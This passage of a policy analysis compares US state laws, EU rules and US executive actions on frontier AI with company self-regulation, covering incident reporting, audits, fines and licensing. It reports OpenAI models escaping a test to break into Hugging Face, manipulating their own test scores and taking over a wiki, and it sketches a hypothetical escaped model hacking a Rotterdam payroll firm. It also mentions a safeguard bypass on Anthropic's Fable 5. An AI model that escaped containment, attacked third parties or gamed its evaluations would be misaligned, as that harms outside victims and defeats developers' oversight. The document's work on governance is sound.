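But none of the three laws sets a level of safety. The company describes how it chooses its thresholds, and no official has to approve them or the release of a model. A framework with a very high threshold could satisfy the law as long as the company published and followed it.

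A company can also lower its standards later. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026, when SB 53 already applied. Under the law, a company only has to publish a justification for such a change. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking the promises they make.

The case for this design, as for the EU's Code, is that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The more modest argument in SB 53's opening findings is that the major developers already had frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Disclosure at least gives lawmakers information they can use if they want stricter rules. California's technology department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

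The incident rules set short deadlines but cover a narrow range of events. If somebody steals a model's weights, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU's Code, a company reports such a theft within five days even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control also counts only if it hurts someone. OpenAI's models injured nobody, as far as is known, when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The company would have had to report that breach in California only if the models had deceived it to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. It is arguable that these conditions were met, since the models had manipulated their own test scores.

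California's legislators narrowed these rules through amendments. According to a California Assembly analysis, the amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill.

New York's law went through a similar process. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, then signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version requires no outside audits, has no whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

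The remaining fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could pay at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. The AI Act's maximum for the same company is $300 million.

California protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking SB 53, they can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the company may not retaliate. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it would have helped little in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, which was partly about what staff had told METR.

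### The first compulsory audits

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

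An auditor who found that a developer had ignored its own threshold for biological weapons would have to report it, but could report no violations if the developer had followed a threshold that was far too high. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of models' cyberattack capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers would give the government such models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" received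 them, and officials would help select those partners.

The order deals with cyberattacks. Its tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which the state laws and the EU's Code include. Section 3(c) says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

### Anthropic's two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different instrument, a Commerce Department letter telling Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Both models returned on 1 July.

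Both sides agree that a tester found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the trick could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or take the model down. Anthropic replied that the trick was narrow and exposed only a few minor software weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That makes the order look selective, particularly as the Pentagon was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic. The technical evidence that would settle the dispute was not public when Rozenshtein wrote.

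The government did not publish its legal basis either. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose such a control on a single company by letter, without consulting the public first. It had done this for advanced chips, but never before for access to an AI model.

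The export regulations are poorly suited to chatbots. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software running on American servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it adequately. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Biden administration had created a control category for model weights, but Trump officials rescinded the rule in May 2025. The order was lifted after 19 days, so whether the regulations cover remote use of a model may stay unresolved until the government issues another such order.

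Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration, without waiting for a letter. On 26 June, the company confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. It said it did not think this should become "the long-term default" but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release.

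In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and kept it secret. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would learn the details. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. The administration was still refusing to release any in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

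### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The order disclaims licensing, but within a month of its signing, one leading developer had lost two models and another had let officials influence who could use its new one. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) repeats an argument its author first made when Trump signed the order, that the result is de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

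The administration denies this, stressing that the framework is voluntary and meant to balance American leadership in AI with cybersecurity, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports. The law largely supports its position on the order itself. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit would need a statute, that the order cites none, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose a permit without one.

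The denial is right about the legal form, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 without anyone's permission, which it could not have done under a true licensing system. But developers now know what happened to a company that refused a "request", which makes such requests hard to decline. This may be worse for companies than a licence, because a licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to prove, how long officials have to decide and where to appeal. Conner notes that the unpublished framework does not even settle which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which officials keep the security tests classified but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know when to expect a review.

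Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain's AISI, which had the newest models by October after working with both the developers and the US government.

### Attempts to override the states

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Baker Botts' *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits against state AI laws and to conditions on federal funding, but does not cancel any state law. To override state laws (pre-emption), the government would need an act of Congress or a court ruling that they conflict with existing federal law.

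Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. But the argument is weak against the California, New York and Illinois laws, because their definitions and thresholds match. A company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have met most of what California and New York require. All three laws also let state officials accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

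OpenAI has proposed a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. The duties would then apply nationwide, but states could no longer add stricter ones, as Illinois did with audits.

Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The bill would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

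### Anthropic's draft bill and the elections

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. They objected that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

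After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because a court would have made the Commerce Department produce its evidence about Fable 5. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. A model's dangers before release are mostly probabilities, and by the time officials could prove a disaster was close, it might be too late to prevent it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November elections and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas that could make the secret framework public. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests, but reported that campaign groups backed by the industry did poorly and those in favour of safety rules did well. It judged strong legislation much more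 likely than before the elections.

Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A bill that did nothing except pre-empt state laws now has little chance in a Democratic Congress, and Trump may veto a strict federal law, so the three state laws could remain the country's main written rules for frontier developers for some time.

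### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea put its rules into one national law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell people when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, the Act's term for systems in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and lending. High-impact systems also need risk management, human oversight and records of the safety measures. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A fine of that size would barely affect a frontier developer, so the Act's force will depend more on the science ministry's power to inspect companies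 and order them to correct violations.

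## Government rules and self-regulation compared

Neither the EU, Britain nor any American state has set a common limit on how much risk a frontier model may pose, so each developer sets its own, as it does under a purely voluntary framework. The regimes differ in who outside the company sees its reasoning, what penalties it faces for ignoring its own limits, and whether anyone else can stop a model.

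### The same questions for each regime

| Question | Company framework alone | AI Act with the Code | Britain | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | The company | The company, which must publish how it sets its thresholds |
| Who tests? | The company and evaluators it invites | The company and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | The company, and AISI if the company agrees | The company, which must report how far it used outsiders |
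| What must it disclose? | Whatever it has promised | Full reports to the AI Office, and summaries to the public where necessary | Nothing under AI law | Its framework, a report on each new model, and some incidents |
| Who can order a stop? | Its own leaders | The Commission | Nobody under AI law | No official under these two laws |
| What does a breach cost? | No fine for the broken promise itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing under AI law | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York |
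| How fast can the rules change? | In days | The 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to publication | AISI can change its tests at once; a new law needs Parliament | New York amended its law about three months after the governor signed it |
| What is exempt? | Whatever the company leaves out | Research and testing before release, though lawyers dispute how far this goes | Frontier models as such, since no general AI law exists | Models at or below 10^26 operations; most duties also spare firms with revenue of $500 million or less |

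The American federal government does not fit in the table, because its power over releases comes from export controls and private pressure. It showed in June 2026 that it could remove a model from the market faster than any of these regimes could, but developers have no published rule for when it will do so.

The columns also overlap more than the table shows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under California's law and its public summary under the Code. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A company therefore writes much of the text that a regulator later holds it to. METR notes that the commitments in that text are legally binding in California.

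### One escaped model under five sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only the testers have used it. On Monday 1 March 2027, it finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a payroll company in Rotterdam and copies staff records. Nobody is hurt. The developer discovers this at noon on Wednesday 3 March. It has signed the Code and sells other models in Europe. The example applies the rules as known in December 2026, with New York's law now in force.

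| Regime | Whom must the developer tell, and by when? | Who may inspect? | Who may order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework alone | Nobody, unless it has promised to | Its staff and invited assessors | Its leaders |
| AI Act with the Code | The AI Office, by Monday 8 March (disputed) | The Commission (disputed) | The Commission (disputed) |
| British practice | Nobody under AI law | AISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody outside the company |
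| California | The Office of Emergency Services, by Thursday 18 March, if the event counts as a critical safety incident (doubtful) | No routine inspector; the attorney general can investigate | No official under SB 53 |
| New York | The state, by noon on Saturday 6 March, on the same condition (doubtful) | No routine inspector; the attorney general can investigate | No official under the RAISE Act |

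When only a company framework applies, the developer's own staff decide what to do after an incident. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, they investigate, then analyse whether a law requires a report or whether other contact with outsiders is advisable. The framework lists notification "from regulators or the press" among the ways the company may first learn of an incident. That is realistic, given how OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face incident, but it means a company can start its own procedure late.

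In Europe, the answer depends on whether the AI Act covers the model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the law might not cover future incidents. The hypothetical case is harder for the Commission than the real one because it involves no model already on sale.

It would be easier to argue that the Act applies if the developer's staff in Dublin had been using the model to write code. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act also applies when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Other EU product rules treat use in a firm's own business as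 commercial, and the Commission's guidelines give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market.

Pistillo concludes that internal use could bring a model under the Act unless the company developed and used it solely for scientific research. Tests before any internal use arguably fall outside the Act. The distinction matters because companies often use models long before they sell them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. But the distinction gives an odd result here, since the duty to report the same break-in would depend on whether programmers in Dublin had access to the model.

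If the Act applies, the developer's initial report needs only basic facts: dates, victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response so far. A full analysis of causes can follow in the final report. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's answer is doubtful for a different reason. SB 53 covers internal models, but its list of reportable incidents is narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. The Rotterdam break-in probably wouldn't meet it either, unless it fell under the rule on models that deceive their developers. New York's list is almost the same, so its shorter deadline would make little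 difference.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026 and blamed the company's lack of safeguards, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. The complaint concerns OpenAI's failures to contain its models during tests, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). A lawsuit can succeed where a reporting rule does not apply, but this one began four months after the break-in, too late to help contain it.

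Small changes to the scenario would change the reporting requirements. If the model had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, California and New York would both require a report, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would set a two-day deadline for reporting serious, irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. If the model had reached the internet but failed to break in anywhere, the event would be a near miss. The Code treats a near miss as a possible reason to update a model report, but sets no deadline for reporting it as an incident.

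In the original story, the payroll company that was attacked has the clearest duty. Staff records are personal data, so the company would normally have 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the Dutch data protection authority. Dutch officials could therefore know about the attack before anyone had to tell them that an AI model was behind it.

### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies know their own models best, that written rules soon go out of date, and that compliance costs favour large firms over small ones.

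The claim that developers know more than regulators is largely true. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 the European Commission still had very little insight into Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. But developers also know less than the claim suggests. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced it. In its framework, OpenAI describes its risk tiers for loss of control as "exploratory", apart from those on self-improvement, and says it is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation. Developers can also share what they know with regulators. Their greater knowledge is a good reason to let them help write the rules and to make them hand over their test results, but a weaker reason to let them judge those results alone.

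California's SB 53 missed the first major escape of an AI model within seven months of taking effect, mostly because of politics rather than because the rule had become outdated. Pho reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, still considers the veto a mistake. Legislators then narrowed the incident definitions in SB 53 before passing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. The company had earlier opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

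The Code is a better example of how rules become outdated. Its deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents fits neither category cleanly. A company can close such a gap in its own policy within days, but it can weaken the policy just as quickly. Speed is therefore an advantage only if somebody checks whether the changes strengthen or weaken the policy.

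The strongest part of the case is that some compliance costs are fixed, and a large firm can spread them over more sales. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that soon after the GDPR began to apply, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors. The vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its rivals. The study covers the short term and a different law, but it is direct evidence that a rule meant to restrain large companies can help them.

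Estimates for the AI Act also suggest that compliance costs for high-risk systems weigh more heavily on small firms. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated these costs by multiplying the hours each task would take by an hourly wage. A company with no compliance measures in place would spend about €29,000 on a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17%. If it also had no quality management system, it would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A set-up cost of €200,000 would add €10,000 per product for a firm with 20 products, but €200,000 for a start-up with one.

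The Commission's impact assessment gave much lower figures, €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The extra cost depends heavily on what a company already does, since a careful company tests its product and keeps records even when no law requires it.

Mueller (2021), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated a total cost of €31 billion over five years in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied the same year that Mueller had applied the 17% to all spending on AI, whereas the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If 10% of spending went on high-risk systems, Mueller's method would give about €3 billion. All these estimates predate the final text and the 2026 amendment's relief for smaller firms. Nobody can measure the real cost until the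 duties start in December 2027.

They also leave out the cost of dealing with several laws at once. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that a single AI decision can break several of them, so penalties can add up. Dealing with overlapping rules is harder for a small firm with no legal department.

The argument that regulation keeps out competitors is much weaker for frontier models. Training one costs tens of millions of euros or more, so the cost of a safety report is unlikely to deter a competitor, and the American state laws spare developers with modest revenue. OpenAI's request for a stronger law could still serve its interests if the new duties were easier for it to meet than for its rivals. That is a reason to read its proposed amendments closely, but the law has a gap regardless of OpenAI's motives.

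### The case for government rules

The justification for government rules is that a model can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

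Lawsuits and damage to its reputation hold a company accountable for such harm to some extent, as a supporter of self-regulation could point out, and OpenAI has since changed how it trains and tests its models. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable culprit, and Hugging Face could not have named one until OpenAI came forward. A company also cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent one than society does.

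Competition also weakens self-regulation. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause because of its rivals' progress, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause. The best counterevidence is Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model. Euractiv reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to step up their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Companies can thus restrain themselves, at least for a while and under close public scrutiny, but none of them can make a reluctant rival do the same.

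A law helps even if it only enforces companies' own promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its new Astra models. In California, the complaint is an allegation that the company broke the law, whereas under a purely voluntary framework it would only be bad publicity.

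The last premise is that outsiders cannot verify what companies claim. The wiki case supports this. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing. Embedded assessors can help, but only at companies that let them in.

A law alone does not solve this problem. The AI Office has the power to test models but discovered none of the known incidents, and California's law relies on reports from the companies. The premise is therefore a stronger reason to pay for inspectors than to add disclosure duties.

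### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical industry association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to accept. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme.

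King and Lenox attribute this to the early programme's lack of effective penalties, which meant a firm with a poor record could join to improve its reputation and change little. The association later required outside certification. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness, since nobody checked whether the signatories kept them.

Nuclear power is the standard example of self-regulation that worked. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors visit and grade each plant, and the chief executives of the other utilities see the results. Rees (1994) argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that this peer pressure made plants safer, because every utility knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

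AI developers face a similar shared threat, and METR's work inside two of them looks a little like INPO's inspections. But INPO had two advantages that METR lacks. Most utilities served separate regions and had little reason to hide safety methods from each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO was also backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down. Its success is therefore better evidence for combining industry inspections with government enforcement than for relying on the industry alone.

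Neither comparison is close. Pollution is easy to count, and nuclear engineers in 1979 understood their reactors better than anyone understands a frontier model.

### Competitiveness and the Brussels effect

*The Future of European Competitiveness*, Mario Draghi's September 2024 report for the Commission, is the most influential text among critics of European regulation. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He also noted that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. A year after the report, he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk AI systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

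The figures show that Europe has many rules and few leading models, but they do not show that the rules caused the shortage of models. The AI Act had been in force for only a month when the report appeared, so it cannot explain a gap that had opened years earlier. Draghi also blamed scarce venture capital, high energy prices and a fragmented single market. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) considers such factors more important than digital regulation. Her argument fits the timing better, though uncertainty about future rules could have discouraged some investors before the Act took effect.

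Regulation might affect competitiveness less if everybody followed the same rules. Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad. Sometimes other governments copy the rules, and sometimes a company applies them worldwide because the EU market is too large to leave and a separate European version would cost more. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in both ways.

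The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's single framework for Europe and California suggests that rules can spread through companies, and a safety test it runs for the AI Office also protects users elsewhere. But developers can easily separate other parts of their business by region. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy alone in 2023, and Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. Strict rules may therefore spread more readily when they concern how a company builds and tests a model than when they concern where it sells one.

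It is harder to show that other governments have copied the EU. In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions. That sequence fits a Brussels effect, but the states chose a higher compute threshold and a narrower list of incidents. They also built their laws around frameworks that American companies had already written, and the EU's Code borrowed from the same frameworks. CSET suggested in 2025 that the Code might come to shape global expectations, but much of what California could adopt from it originated in California.
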